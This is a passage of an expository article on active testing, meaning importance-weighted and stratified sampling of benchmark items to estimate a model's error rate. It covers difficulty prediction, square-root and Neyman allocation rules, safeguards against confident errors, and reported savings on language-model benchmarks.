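Agreement worked fairly well for Qwen but barely beat guessing for InternVL. It identified only 10% to 24% of InternVL's hard questions, as one would expect if the model often repeats the same wrong answer. The hidden-state network is trained on graded answers, so in principle it can learn which kinds of question the model confidently gets wrong.

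The 67% and 68% for hidden states both come from a set of school maths problems, so the method is not reliable everywhere. A network trained on science questions did nearly as well on a general picture-and-text benchmark (89%), but one trained on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, scored only 66% on common-sense questions. A network trained on a Qwen model scored below 50% when applied to a Llama model. Each new model therefore needs its own network and graded answers, and the tester needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't provide.

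The definition of "hard" is also loose, because a model that fails a question 20% of the time will fail at least one of three attempts about half the time. A tester can use the network's output to sort questions, but shouldn't treat it as a failure probability without checking.

### Past results of other evaluators

When many evaluators have already taken the same items, the share who failed each item is an obvious estimate. It needs no new runs, but it gives every evaluator the same difficulty for a given item. A *factor model* uses the same records to make a separate prediction for each evaluator. Wu and colleagues describe each model i by a short list of numbers uᵢ and each question j by a list vⱼ of the same length, and set

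chance that model i passes question j = σ(uᵢ · vⱼ).

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. One can think of u as a model's strengths and v as what a question requires, but the fitting procedure sets the numbers, and they need not match any named skill.

Suppose the two entries happen to correspond to algebra and law. An algebra question has v = (1, 0) and a law question has v = (0, 1). A model with u = (1.5, −0.5) passes the algebra question with probability σ(1.5) = 82% and the law question with probability σ(−0.5) = 38%. For a model with u = (−0.5, 1.5), these probabilities are reversed. If the record contained only these two models, the average failure rate would be 40% for both questions, and the tester could not tell from it that each model is much more likely to fail one question than the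 other.

Wu and colleagues choose the lists that best fit the recorded results, which can have gaps. For a new model, the question lists stay fixed, and the model's own list starts at the average of the earlier models' lists, with uncertainty based on how much those lists varied. Each answer then updates the new model's list. In the example, a failed law question lowers the second entry and raises the predicted difficulty of every other law question, including ones the model has not seen.

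A newly written question has no past results, so it has no list. A new model may also differ from all earlier ones, so the first predictions can be poor. Wu and colleagues mention this risk for evolving models. Their collection covers more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, and few testers outside language model evaluation have nearly as many records.

### A pilot round

A tester without a surrogate or records can run the evaluator on a small random pilot set, group the items by a visible feature such as topic, and use each group's failure rate to predict failures on the untested items in that group. This works for both people and models, and it directly measures the evaluator being tested. It requires correct answers for the pilot items and assumes that the feature is related to failure.

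Failure rates estimated from small groups of items are very rough. With 20 items and a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. Even if the evaluator passes all 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, so the tester should not set that group's difficulty to zero. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to the counts, which changes 0 failures out of 20 to 1 out of 22, or 4.5%.

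### Rating the text of an item

Rating items from their text needs no earlier results, so it is attractive for new items. Human ratings have a mixed record, as the weak correlations for competition maths showed. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can rate how hard exam questions are for people.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) used 1,031 multiple-choice questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. The researchers translated the questions into English and replaced pictures with descriptions. Ten language models rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10, most of the models under eight different prompts. The researchers then compared the ratings with official difficulties calculated from students' results.

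With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlation between predicted and real difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. The typical error ranged from 1.40 to 2.25 points. Predicting the average difficulty for every question would have produced an error of 1.19, lower than that of any of the ten models, although this prediction can't be used to choose items because it doesn't order them. The models also underestimated difficulty, by about 3 points for OpenAI's o3 and about 1 point for most others. Adding a fixed number of points to a model's ratings reduced the error without changing the order, but no model's average error over the prompts fell below 1.57.

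Telling four of the models which country the students came from changed their ratings by only about 0.35 points between countries. For three of the four, the changes did not follow the countries' results in international reading tests. These models' difficulty ratings seem fairly fixed, even when the prompt describes the test-taker.

Most of the models in the ENEM study date from 2024 or 2025. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested newer ones on two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. Twelve models rated the difficulty of 201 USMLE and 158 PANCE questions from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with rank correlations of 0.44 on the USMLE and 0.49 on the PANCE. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.49 means the model would pick the harder of two random questions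 about two times in three. The weakest correlations were 0.10 on the USMLE and 0.02 on the PANCE. A system built for the task, which won a 2024 competition on the same USMLE data, reached 0.25.

The newer models also underestimated difficulty. Ratings were in percentiles and should average about 50, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave average ratings of 19 on the USMLE and 12 on the PANCE. One likely reason is that a strong model can supply facts that many candidates don't know. For example, one PANCE question requires candidates to identify which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, and a candidate who hasn't learned this link will struggle to work it out from the case.

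Xiong and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of earlier questions with their real difficulties and had it write a guide to what makes a question hard. According to the guide, misleading clues and closely competing options make a question hard, while surface features such as length do not. With the guide, the models used more of the scale, and most sorted USMLE questions into five broad difficulty bands more accurately. But the rank correlations of all five commercial models fell on both exams, meaning that they ordered the questions by difficulty less accurately.

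Training on known difficulties can improve predictions. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Razavi and Powers in which a language model rated school questions on features chosen with experts, and a separate statistical model predicted difficulty from those ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty reached 0.87. The questions ran from kindergarten to fifth grade, so part of that correlation may come from telling school years apart, which is easier than finding the hard questions within a single exam.

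### Hard on average or hard for this evaluator

Exam statistics, text ratings and the share of past failures describe difficulty for an average test-taker. The evaluator's own confidence, its disagreement with a surrogate, its hidden states and a pilot round give some information about the particular evaluator being tested. The factor model starts with an estimate for the average test-taker and adjusts it to the individual evaluator as answers come in.

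Average difficulty is still a reasonable starting point, and pilot results can be used to adjust it for a new evaluator. Suppose past evaluators failed one item 30% of the time and another 60%, and the new evaluator's odds of failing in the pilot are about half theirs. Halving the odds for each item gives predictions of 18% and 43%. (Item response theory does this more systematically, with a single ability for each evaluator.) The adjustment works for an evaluator who is better than average in every subject, but not for one who is strong in algebra and weak in law, because it keeps the items in the same order of difficulty.

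### Checking the predictions against a pilot

Whatever the source, a tester can check the predictions before relying on them. The check needs a random pilot whose results played no part in making the predictions. The tester groups the pilot items by predicted difficulty, adds up the predictions in each group to get the expected number of failures, and compares this with the number observed. Here is an invented pilot of 300 items:

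| Predicted difficulty | Items | Average prediction | Expected failures | Observed failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 180 | 4% | 7.2 | 16 | 9% |
| 10% to 30% | 60 | 20% | 12 | 13 | 22% |
| 30% to 60% | 40 | 45% | 18 | 17 | 43% |
| Over 60% | 20 | 75% | 15 | 12 | 60% |
| All items | 300 | 17% | 52.2 | 58 | 19% |

The observed failure rate rises from group to group, so the predictions sort the items well. The total of 58 failures also looks consistent with the predictions, because it is only 5.8 more than expected and chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 5.5.

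The problem is in the group of items with the lowest predicted failure rates. The evaluator failed almost 9 more of these items than expected, and the standard deviation from chance is only about 2.6. These failures are the heavily weighted, confident errors that agreement and the evaluator's own confidence tend not to predict.

Before changing anything, the tester should check the answer key for the 16 failures, since some may be correct answers with wrong labels. If the failures are real, the simplest fix is to multiply the predictions in that group by 16/7.2, or about 2.2, which raises their average from 4% to 9%. The new figure is uncertain by about 2 percentage points. The top group had 12 failures against 15 expected, but chance could produce that gap among 20 items, so it doesn't justify an adjustment.

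A good match in every group is not enough. Predicting 19% for every item would match this pilot almost perfectly but give the tester no way to choose between items. The check also applies only to the evaluator that took the pilot, so a new model version or a different group of people needs a new check.

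## Choosing the sampling probabilities

Once every item has a predicted difficulty, the tester must decide how strongly to favour the hard ones. In the earlier example, drawing items in proportion to their difficulty was no more precise than random sampling. The best probabilities are more even than those proportional to difficulty, and they depend on how the tester will correct the score.

### If the tester knew every result in advance

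Suppose the tester already knew which 140 of the 1,000 items the evaluator would fail, and drew only from those, each with probability 1/140. Every drawn item would have a loss of 1 and an importance weight of 140/1,000 = 0.14, so the first draw alone would give the exact error rate of 14%. In general, drawing items in proportion to their loss makes the weighted loss L/(Nq) the same on every draw, so the estimate has zero variance. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the sampling rule used the true losses. With LURE, a single draw gave the exact answer.

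The self-normalised mean can't reach zero variance here because it divides by the sum of the weights, so the sample must include passing items as well as failing ones. The best sampling rule for this estimator, from Sawade and colleagues, draws each item in proportion to the distance between its loss and the average loss. In our pool that distance is 0.86 for a failing item and 0.14 for a passing one, so half the draws go to the 140 failing items and half to the 860 passing ones. After 100 draws, the standard error is still about 2.4 points.

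In practice the losses are unknown, so testers usually use the expected loss instead. This is not the best rule when the results are uncertain, although Kossen and colleagues described it as the best a tester could hope for, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* also calls it optimal. For right-or-wrong scores the expected loss is p, which gives the proportional rule.

### Why the best rule is a square root

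The variance of the plain weighted mean depends on the squares of the weighted losses. An item comes up with probability q and then contributes L/(Nq), so it adds E[L²]/(N²q) to the average square, where E means the expected value. For right-or-wrong scores L² equals L, so E[L²] is simply p. With R for the error rate of the pool,

variance of one draw = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ/qᵢ − R², summed over all items in the pool.

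The tester can't change R, so they must make the sum as small as possible while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1. Moving a tiny amount of probability from item j to item i lowers item i's term at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ² and raises item j's term at a rate of pⱼ/qⱼ². If the two rates differ, the tester can reduce the sum by moving probability to the item with the higher rate. The best probabilities therefore make p/q² the same for every item, which means that **q is proportional to √p**.

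The formula also shows that the proportional rule gives no lower variance than random sampling, however widely the difficulties in the pool vary. If q is p divided by the sum of all the difficulties, every term pᵢ/qᵢ equals that sum, and the variance of one draw is R − R². Random sampling, with q = 1/N, gives the same value.

In our example, the proportional rule gives the few easy failures such large weights that they cancel everything gained on the hard items. The square-root rule brings the weights closer together, from 2.8 for easy items and 0.28 for hard ones to 1.43 and 0.45.

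The square-root rule lowers the variance of one draw by exactly the variance of √p across the items in the pool, so it doesn't help if all items are equally difficult.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* states that when a loss of any kind is unknown, its root mean square, √E[L²], is a better basis for the sampling probabilities than its expected value. The two rules give identical probabilities if every item's loss is uncertain by the same percentage of its expected value. They differ a lot for right-or-wrong scoring, because an easy item's loss is almost always 0 but occasionally 1.

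The same sum appears in work on choosing training examples. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) derives an upper bound on a trained model's expected loss that includes each example's estimated loss divided by its sampling probability. The bound is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the square root of the estimated loss.

When drawing without replacement, the tester can apply the square-root rule to the items still in the pool. This minimises only the next draw's contribution to the variance. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* takes this one-step approach because the best plan for a whole test is too hard to compute.

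### When the estimate starts from predictions

The prediction-adjusted estimate weights the gap between result and prediction instead of the loss. If the predicted probability p is right, the average squared gap is p(1−p), so by the same argument as before, the best q is proportional to √(p(1−p)). Wu and colleagues prove that, if the tester knows the true probabilities, this is the only rule with the lowest variance and it stays the same throughout the test.

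The two square-root rules treat very hard items differently. The √p rule draws an item with a 95% chance of failure more than four times as often as one with a 5% chance. The √(p(1−p)) rule draws these two items equally often, because both results are nearly certain and the prediction already accounts for them. It most often draws items with a chance of failure near 50%.

A different pool, with 100 items at 95% difficulty and 900 at 5%, would also have an error rate of 14%. With the plain weighted mean, the √p rule lowers the standard error for 100 draws from 3.5 to 2.6 points. When the estimate uses accurate predictions, random sampling is best, and drawing the hard items more often gains nothing. The standard error is then only 2.2 points.

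| Estimator | Best q is proportional to | Hard items' share of draws in the pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted mean | √p | 44% |
| Self-normalised mean | √(p(1−R)² + (1−p)R²) | 40% |
| Prediction-adjusted estimate | √(p(1−p)) | 36% |

The stratified mean leads to the same 36%, as explained below. The rule for the self-normalised mean applies to large samples and needs a rough guess at R, the number the test is meant to estimate.

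*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* tested whether matching the sampling rule to the estimator matters. Its method calculates the evaluator's loss using labels from a cheap model, and uses this to remove part of the variation in the true losses before applying LURE. It draws items according to how large the remainder is likely to be. The researchers compared this method with three alternatives: its sampling rule with ordinary LURE, and a prediction-powered estimator with either LURE's usual sampling rule or random draws. Pairing the prediction-powered estimator with its own sampling rule did better than all three alternatives on four representative datasets.

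That method also requires choosing λ, which sets how much of the cheap model's loss to subtract. If λ is too large, the estimate is worse than plain LURE. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, λ = 1 helps if the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction is above 0.5, while λ = 0.5 helps if it is above 0.25. λ = 0.5 is therefore safer when the cheap model is mediocre.

### Precision and failures found

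The next table applies the formulas to 100 draws with replacement from the pool of 1,000. The figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that the predicted difficulties are right.

| Sampling rule and estimator | Failures found | Uncorrected accuracy | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain score | 14 | 86% | 3.5 points |
| Random, with predictions | 14 | 86% | 3.0 points |
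| √(p(1−p)), with predictions | 21 | 79% | 2.7 points |
| √p, plain weighted mean | 25 | 75% | 2.9 points |
| p, plain weighted mean | 37 | 63% | 3.5 points |
| Hard items only | 50 | 50% | cannot be corrected |

Most of the gain in precision comes from the predictions rather than from drawing hard items more often. A plain random test would need about 160 items to match the 2.7 points in the third row, and about 137 to match random draws with predictions. A tester who has good predictions and wants to keep the sampling simple could reasonably use them with random draws.

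The proportional rule looks better if the tester also wants examples of mistakes, because it finds more of them than the √p rule, though its accuracy estimate is less precise. Drawing only hard items finds 13 more mistakes than the proportional rule, but the tester loses the accuracy estimate.

Adding predictions does not improve the proportional rule in this example. The standard error is still 3.5 points because the easy items get too few draws. Drawing in proportion to the smaller of p and 1−p, a common measure of uncertainty, has the same result, because in our pool it also gives hard items 71% of the draws. Wu and colleagues used this measure, which they credit to Zrnic and Candès, in one of the methods they compared with their own. The measure ranks the items sensibly, but drawing in proportion to it favors the uncertain ones too heavily.

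### Neyman allocation

When the tester divides the pool into groups and uses the stratified mean, the question becomes how many draws to give each group. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes

draws from group g proportional to N_g × σ_g,

where N_g is the number of items in the group and σ_g is the standard deviation of their results. For right-or-wrong scores, σ_g is √(p(1−p)), with p the average failure rate of the group. The easy items in our pool get 800 × 0.218 = 174 parts and the hard ones 200 × 0.5 = 100 parts, so a test of 100 has about 64 easy items and 36 hard ones. Its standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 points if the draws follow the sizes of the groups (80 and 20).

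The exact split is not critical. Fifty draws from each group would give a standard error of 2.8 points. But the proportional rule's split, 29 easy and 71 hard draws, brings it back to 3.5.

A tester doesn't know σ_g before the test. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* replaces it with √(p(1−p)) + δ, taking p from how consistently a surrogate answers the questions in each group. The constant δ keeps a group from losing nearly all its draws when the surrogate always gives the same answer. The paper sets δ to 0.75, which is larger than the maximum of √(p(1−p)), 0.5, so the allocation is quite cautious. In our pool it would give hard items 24% of the draws instead of 36%, with a standard error of 2.8 points.

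The paper compared several allocations across the same five groups on a corrected version of MMLU. The evaluator was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the surrogate was a 2-billion-parameter one. The table shows each allocation's mean squared error as a share of the error from random sampling, averaged over tests of 50 to 800 questions.

| Draws from each group | Error relative to random sampling |
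|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 91.4% |
| The same number from every group | 90.9% |
| In proportion to the square root of its size | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman allocation | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The approximation comes close to the ideal, though small differences in these results mean little. At 100 questions, the approximation appeared to beat the true Neyman allocation (80.7% versus 85.7%), which can only be due to chance or to rounding the number of draws. With 3,000 repetitions, each figure is uncertain by roughly 3 points.

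Other settings had similarly little effect. Values of δ from 0.5 to 1 gave nearly the same error, and larger values did worse because they moved the allocation back towards being proportional to group size. The paper did not report a value below 0.5. Five groups did slightly better than three or eight. Having too few groups puts easy and hard questions in the same group, while having too many leaves very few draws for each.

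The best allocation also depends on how much time or money each item takes to run or label. The best number of draws from group g is proportional to N_g × σ_g divided by the square root of that amount. If each hard item in our pool takes four times as much expert time as an easy one, hard items should get about 22% of the draws, slightly more than their 20% share of the pool.

### When a supposedly safe item fails

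So far the predicted difficulties have been right. The serious risk is the kind of confident error described earlier. The tester rarely draws one, but a single draw can dominate the estimate.

Suppose that 20 of the 800 easy items are confident errors. The tester rates their difficulty at 0.1%, but the evaluator always fails them. The true error rate of the pool is now 15.9%. Under the √p rule, each of these items has an importance weight of 10. In about four out of five tests of 100 draws, none of these items is drawn, and the estimate is on average 2 points too low. In the remaining tests, each one drawn adds 10 points to the estimated error rate. The estimates still average 15.9% over many tests, but that average is of little use to a tester who runs only one.

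Real predictions contain errors of this kind. Kossen and colleagues found that an image classifier's own uncertainty underestimated some of its largest losses by orders of magnitude. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* reports that LURE did worse than random sampling on two image collections, and suggests that the surrogate had tracked the losses poorly.

The following table compares ways of limiting the damage, again for 100 draws with replacement. The first results column is for accurate predictions and the second is for the pool with 20 confident errors. All rows except the last use the plain weighted mean.

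| Sampling rule | Standard error, accurate predictions | Standard error, 20 confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| p | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| √p | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| √p, tempered with exponent ½ | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| √p, with 5% of draws at random | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| √p, with 20% of draws at random | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| √p, with 50% of draws at random | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Two groups, Neyman allocation, stratified mean | 2.7 | 3.1 |

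The proportional rule does very badly here, because a single confident error adds 139 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Adjusting the estimate with predictions doesn't remove the problem, because the predictions are wrong about exactly these items. With the √(p(1−p)) rule, the adjusted estimate has a standard error of 4.9 points.

The stratified mean is least affected by confident errors. It gives all drawn items in a group the same weight, so one failure in the easy group adds only about 1.3 points, whatever the item's rating. This fits the finding mentioned earlier that semantic entropy helped a stratified mean but not LURE. The protection depends on using broad groups, so that confident errors are mixed with many ordinary easy items that the tester draws reasonably often.

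### Tempering and uniform mixing

*Tempering* means raising every sampling probability to a power β between 0 and 1, then rescaling them to sum to 1. β = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and β = 0 makes all items equally likely. The √p rule is itself the proportional rule tempered with β = ½. Tempering the √p rule with β = ½ reduces the ratio between a hard and an easy item's probability from 3.2 to 1.8. In the table, the result is 0.1 points worse when the predictions are right and 1.4 points better when they miss confident errors.

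Tempering still lets an item's probability come close to zero if its rating is low enough. *Uniform mixing* prevents this by making a fixed share τ of the draws at random:

q = τ/N + (1 − τ) × q₀,

where q₀ is the probability under the original rule. No item's probability can now fall below τ/N, so no importance weight can exceed 1/τ. The same limit applies to the weights in LURE.

With a small τ, a single failure can still move the plain estimate a lot. The largest possible jump is 1/(τM) for a test of M draws. With τ = 0.05, a weight can be as high as 20, so one failure in 100 draws can move the estimate by 20 percentage points. A tester who wants no single failure to count for more than 5 points needs a τ of at least 0.2 for 100 draws, but only 0.02 for 1,000.

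The limit on the weights also limits the variance. For a pool with an error rate of 14% and 100 draws, the standard error of the plain weighted mean can't exceed 16.7 percentage points at τ = 0.05 or 5.1 points at τ = 0.5, however bad the predictions are. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* proves a similar bound for draws without replacement. Such guarantees can be too weak to be useful. Wu and colleagues calculated that one standard inequality, with τ = 0.05 and 1,200 draws, would give a 95% confidence interval extending 157 points on either side of the estimate.

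Making more of the draws at random protects against inaccurate predictions with little loss of precision. In the table, a random share of 50% raises the standard error by only 0.1 points when the predictions are accurate. When they are inaccurate, this share still gives better results than pure random sampling, because the hard items get extra draws. For a short test with untested predictions, a random share between 20% and 50% seems more sensible than 5%.

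Kossen and colleagues used a related safeguard called clipping, which raises any probability below a fifth of the random-sampling probability to that level. Like τ = 0.2, this limits the weights to about 5, but it preserves the ranking of the other items and adds draws only where the original probability was very low.

The right amount of flattening depends on how good the predictions are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* uses robust optimisation, which allows for errors in its inputs, to look for the best point between random and active sampling given the quality of the uncertainty scores. The resulting estimator is meant never to be worse than one based on random sampling. When the scores are reliable, it usually also beats standard active inference.

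### A schedule that changes during the test

Predictions for a new evaluator tend to improve as its answers come in, so the best amount of flattening can change too. The method of Wu and colleagues starts almost at random and becomes more selective. It gives each question two scores:

- The *precision score* is √(p(1−p)), calculated from the current predictions.
- The *learning score* estimates how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about the model's overall accuracy by improving the predictions for other questions. It favours questions with uncertain results that call on the same strengths as much of the rest of the pool.

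At each draw, the method rescales both scores to add up to 1 and averages them, with a share α for the learning score. It then tempers the result with exponent β and mixes in random draws with share τ. Over the test, α falls from nearly 1 to 0 and β rises from nearly 0 to its final value, at speeds that the tester sets in advance. For instance, in a test of 200 draws, α might reach 0 halfway through and β might reach 1 after a quarter of the draws:

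| Draw | Learning score's share α | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 and later | 0 | 1 |

The first draws are close to random despite the high α, because the exponent β is near 0 and makes all questions almost equally likely to be drawn. The learning score matters most in the next stage, when β has risen and α is still well above 0. From draw 100 onwards, the method follows the √(p(1−p)) rule, except for the random share.

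Wu and colleagues chose the settings by trying combinations on earlier models and keeping the one with the narrowest confidence intervals. A final β of 1 and τ = 0.05 worked well across most conditions, but the best speeds for α and β varied. These defaults come from tests with hundreds or thousands of draws and, in most conditions, a large record of past results. They are less suitable for a test of 100 items with rough predictions, where a weight of 20 does much more harm.

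Becoming more selective did not always help in the paper's experiments. When only 0.1% of the past results were available, the method no longer outperformed simpler ones at the two largest test sizes. The paper attributes this to the method relying too heavily on poor predictions once the tempering had worn off.

Too much selectivity probably also helps explain why the fixed-order version mentioned earlier gave narrower intervals than their method in large tests, though it gave wider ones when the test covered less than about 10% of the pool. Besides avoiding repeated draws, the fixed-order version worked best with τ = 0.75, close to random sampling, while their method often used 0.05 and so had larger weights. In large tests, the predictions had mostly settled, and concentrating on selected questions added little information about the model.

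## How much adaptive sampling has saved on language models

Reported savings from adaptive sampling on language models range from zero to 95% of the test items. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the tester knew beforehand and in how each study measured the savings.

In most of the experiments, researchers take a pool of items for which they already have every result, simulate a shorter test many times, and compare the estimates with the true value. They usually measure squared error relative to random sampling. Squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items, so a relative error of 75% means that about 75 chosen items give as accurate an estimate as 100 random ones.

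### Choosing labels with a surrogate

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* tested LURE on short-text classification. The evaluators were the Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, each given an instruction either alone or with 50 labelled examples. The same two models, with examples, served as surrogates. The pools held 2,200 sentences from financial news, 10,000 from film reviews, 6,000 from a white-supremacist forum (hate speech or not) and 6,000 from film reviews and plot summaries (subjective or objective).

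The median reduction in squared error was 32% across these four tasks, four evaluators, two surrogates and all test sizes up to 400 labels. The reductions were largest for weak evaluators. With 400 labels on the subjective-or-objective task, LURE cut the error by 84% for the 70-billion-parameter model without examples, but few testers need a precise score for a model that got 55% of the sentences right when guessing would get about 50%.

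With examples in the prompt, both models reached accuracies of 89% to 96% on the four tasks. The table shows LURE's error for these stronger evaluators with 100 labels, as a share of random sampling's error, calculated from the paper's published errors. It also includes MMLU, with a pool of 7,000 questions and five examples per prompt. The number in brackets, which the paper gives for the first four tasks, is the correlation between the surrogate's predicted loss and the actual loss.

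| Task | 7B evaluator, 7B surrogate | 7B evaluator, 70B surrogate | 70B evaluator, 7B surrogate | 70B evaluator, 70B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 63% (0.59) | 30% (0.71) | 62% (0.39) | 49% (0.63) |
| Subjective or objective | 67% (0.65) | 28% (0.80) | 125% (−0.03) | 76% (0.36) |
| Hate speech | 82% (0.38) | 64% (0.56) | 114% (0.15) | 95% (0.46) |
| Film reviews | 88% (0.45) | 68% (0.53) | 87% (0.22) | 178% (0.29) |
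| MMLU | 86% | 43% | 123% | 110% |

LURE worked best when a strong surrogate predicted the losses of a weaker evaluator. Testers usually want the reverse, a surrogate that takes less compute to run than the evaluator. With a 7-billion-parameter surrogate and a 70-billion-parameter evaluator, LURE did worse than random sampling on three of the five tasks. The surrogate's small size doesn't fully explain this, because with the newer Gemma 3 model as surrogate, which has only 4 billion parameters, the error for the same evaluator was between 51% and 102% of random sampling's.

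The correlations explain most of the pattern. Every pair that cut the error by at least half on the first four tasks had a correlation above 0.6. The worst result, 178%, came from the film reviews, and the paper attributes it to wrong labels.

### Written answers scored right or wrong

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* used evaluators that wrote out their answers. A program extracted each final answer and marked it right or wrong. The paper tested LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, token uncertainty and semantic entropy, on four benchmarks with 100 labels each. Neither version beat random sampling on any benchmark.

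The paper's stratified method did better, reducing mean squared error by up to 28% at 70 labels, which means a standard error about 15% smaller. The next table shows how many labels each approach needed for the same squared error, based on 3,000 simulated tests per setting.

| Benchmark | Pool | Surrogate and evaluator | Random labels | Stratified labels | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (57 school and university subjects) | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
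| MMLU-Pro (harder, mostly technical questions) | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about pictures) | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

These savings amount to between 8 and 74 labels. The surrogate has to answer every question in the pool ten times to achieve them, which means 1,980 answers to save 8 labels on GPQA-Diamond and 120,320 to save 74 on MMLU-Pro. That can still be worthwhile, since small models are cheap to run and a single GPQA question may need several experts to agree on the answer. It makes little sense if a program can check the answers and the evaluator is also cheap to run.

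The grouping method made little difference. On MMLU-Redux, the paper's own method, which puts all questions with zero semantic entropy into one group, had an average error that was 83.7% of random sampling's. Three standard ways of dividing the same scores into groups gave between 84.7% and 86.1%.

### Why the two LURE results differ

The classification experiments used *log loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Many losses are small but not zero, which makes LURE's weights less dangerous.

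Suppose the average log loss in a pool is 0.3 and the tester draws items in proportion to their predicted loss. An item with a predicted loss of 0.03 then has a weight of about 10. If its actual loss is 0.06, twice the prediction, the weighted result is only 0.6, twice the average. Now suppose answers are scored as right or wrong and the error rate is 30%. An item with a predicted failure rate of 3% also has a weight of about 10, but if the evaluator fails it, the weighted result is 10, about 33 times the average.

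With right-or-wrong scoring, drawing in proportion to difficulty is also no more precise than random sampling, even with perfect predictions, as the calculations for the pool of 1,000 showed. Semantic entropy is a still rougher guide, because it isn't a failure probability. Many questions had an entropy of exactly zero, so a rule based on entropy alone would almost never draw them and would give any failure among them a huge weight. The paper also identifies the weights as a problem. A fairer test of LURE on written answers would use square-root probabilities and make some of the draws at random.

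Another difference is that the tester in the main classification experiments compared the surrogate's predictions with the evaluator's on every item, while the two LURE versions for written answers used only the surrogate's uncertainty. This can't be the full explanation, because *Scaling Up Active Testing* also reported good results from a version that used only the surrogate's uncertainty, for the 7-billion-parameter surrogate and 70-billion-parameter evaluator.

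The classification study reports the *median* squared error over repeated tests, while the study of written answers reports the *mean*. Large weights produce occasional very bad estimates, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median. Suppose 5 of the 800 easy items in the pool of 1,000 are confident errors with a predicted difficulty of 0.1%, and the tester makes 100 draws under the √p rule. In about 95% of tests, the tester draws none of the five, and the estimate tends to be closer to the truth than one from random sampling. In the other 5%, drawing a single one of these errors adds about 10 points to the estimate. The median squared error is then about a quarter lower than with random sampling, but the mean squared error is about 6% higher. The 32% reduction in the median therefore doesn't show that LURE also lowered the mean.

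### Using the results of earlier models

Wu and colleagues report much larger savings, but they started with far more information. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They sorted about 4,400 models by release date, used the older half's results as past data and tested the newer half. One question pool was MMLU-Pro, and the other combined five benchmarks with 9,574 questions in total. Each test used between 2.5% and 25% of a pool, and they ran 100 repetitions for each model and test size.

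With complete past results, their method had an *effective sample size* of four to five times the number of questions asked. Effective sample size is the number of randomly drawn questions that would give the same precision. For example, 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro had an effective sample size of 7,515. The researchers compared their method with simpler ones that used at most each question's average past pass rate. Their method had 1.8 to 2.4 times the effective sample size of the best simpler method, even when they picked that best one after seeing the results.

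The comparison with random sampling seems too favourable to adaptive sampling. In the paper's random baseline, the tester decides separately whether to ask each question, then divides the number of right answers by the *planned* number of questions, even if the actual number was different. For a model with 40% accuracy, this makes the variance about 1.7 times that of an ordinary average over a fixed number of questions. The conversion to 7,515 questions also ignores that a random test without repeats becomes more precise as it uses up the pool. With both corrections, an ordinary random test of such a model would need about 3,500 questions to match the 1,500 chosen adaptively. The saving is still large, but it is a factor of 2.3 instead of 5.

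The savings depend on how well the records predict the new model's results. Wu and colleagues divided the new models into four equal groups by how accurately the factor model predicted their results before testing began. On tests covering 7.5% of the combined pool, the effective sample size was 2.6 times the number of questions for the group with the worst predictions (66% right) and 5.4 times for the group with the best (80% right).

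In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that random sampling stays competitive when new models outgrow the old ones. This is a serious objection, because a laboratory most needs a reliable score for a model that is better than anything in its records. Wu and colleagues checked two related situations on the combined pool:

- They removed the newest half of the past models. The effective sample size was still 3.3 to 3.6 times the number of questions, compared with at most 2.2 for the best simpler method.
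- They removed all 131 past models from the Qwen2.5 and QwQ families, then tested 321 newer models from those families. The multiplier was 2.5 for the smallest test and 3.6 for the largest of the three sizes they tried.

These results suggest that records can stay useful for some time, but they don't quite answer the objection, because a model released later isn't necessarily better than all earlier ones. This is especially true on a public leaderboard with many modified versions of the same base models. To answer the objection, the researchers would have to report the savings separately for models that scored higher than every model in the records.

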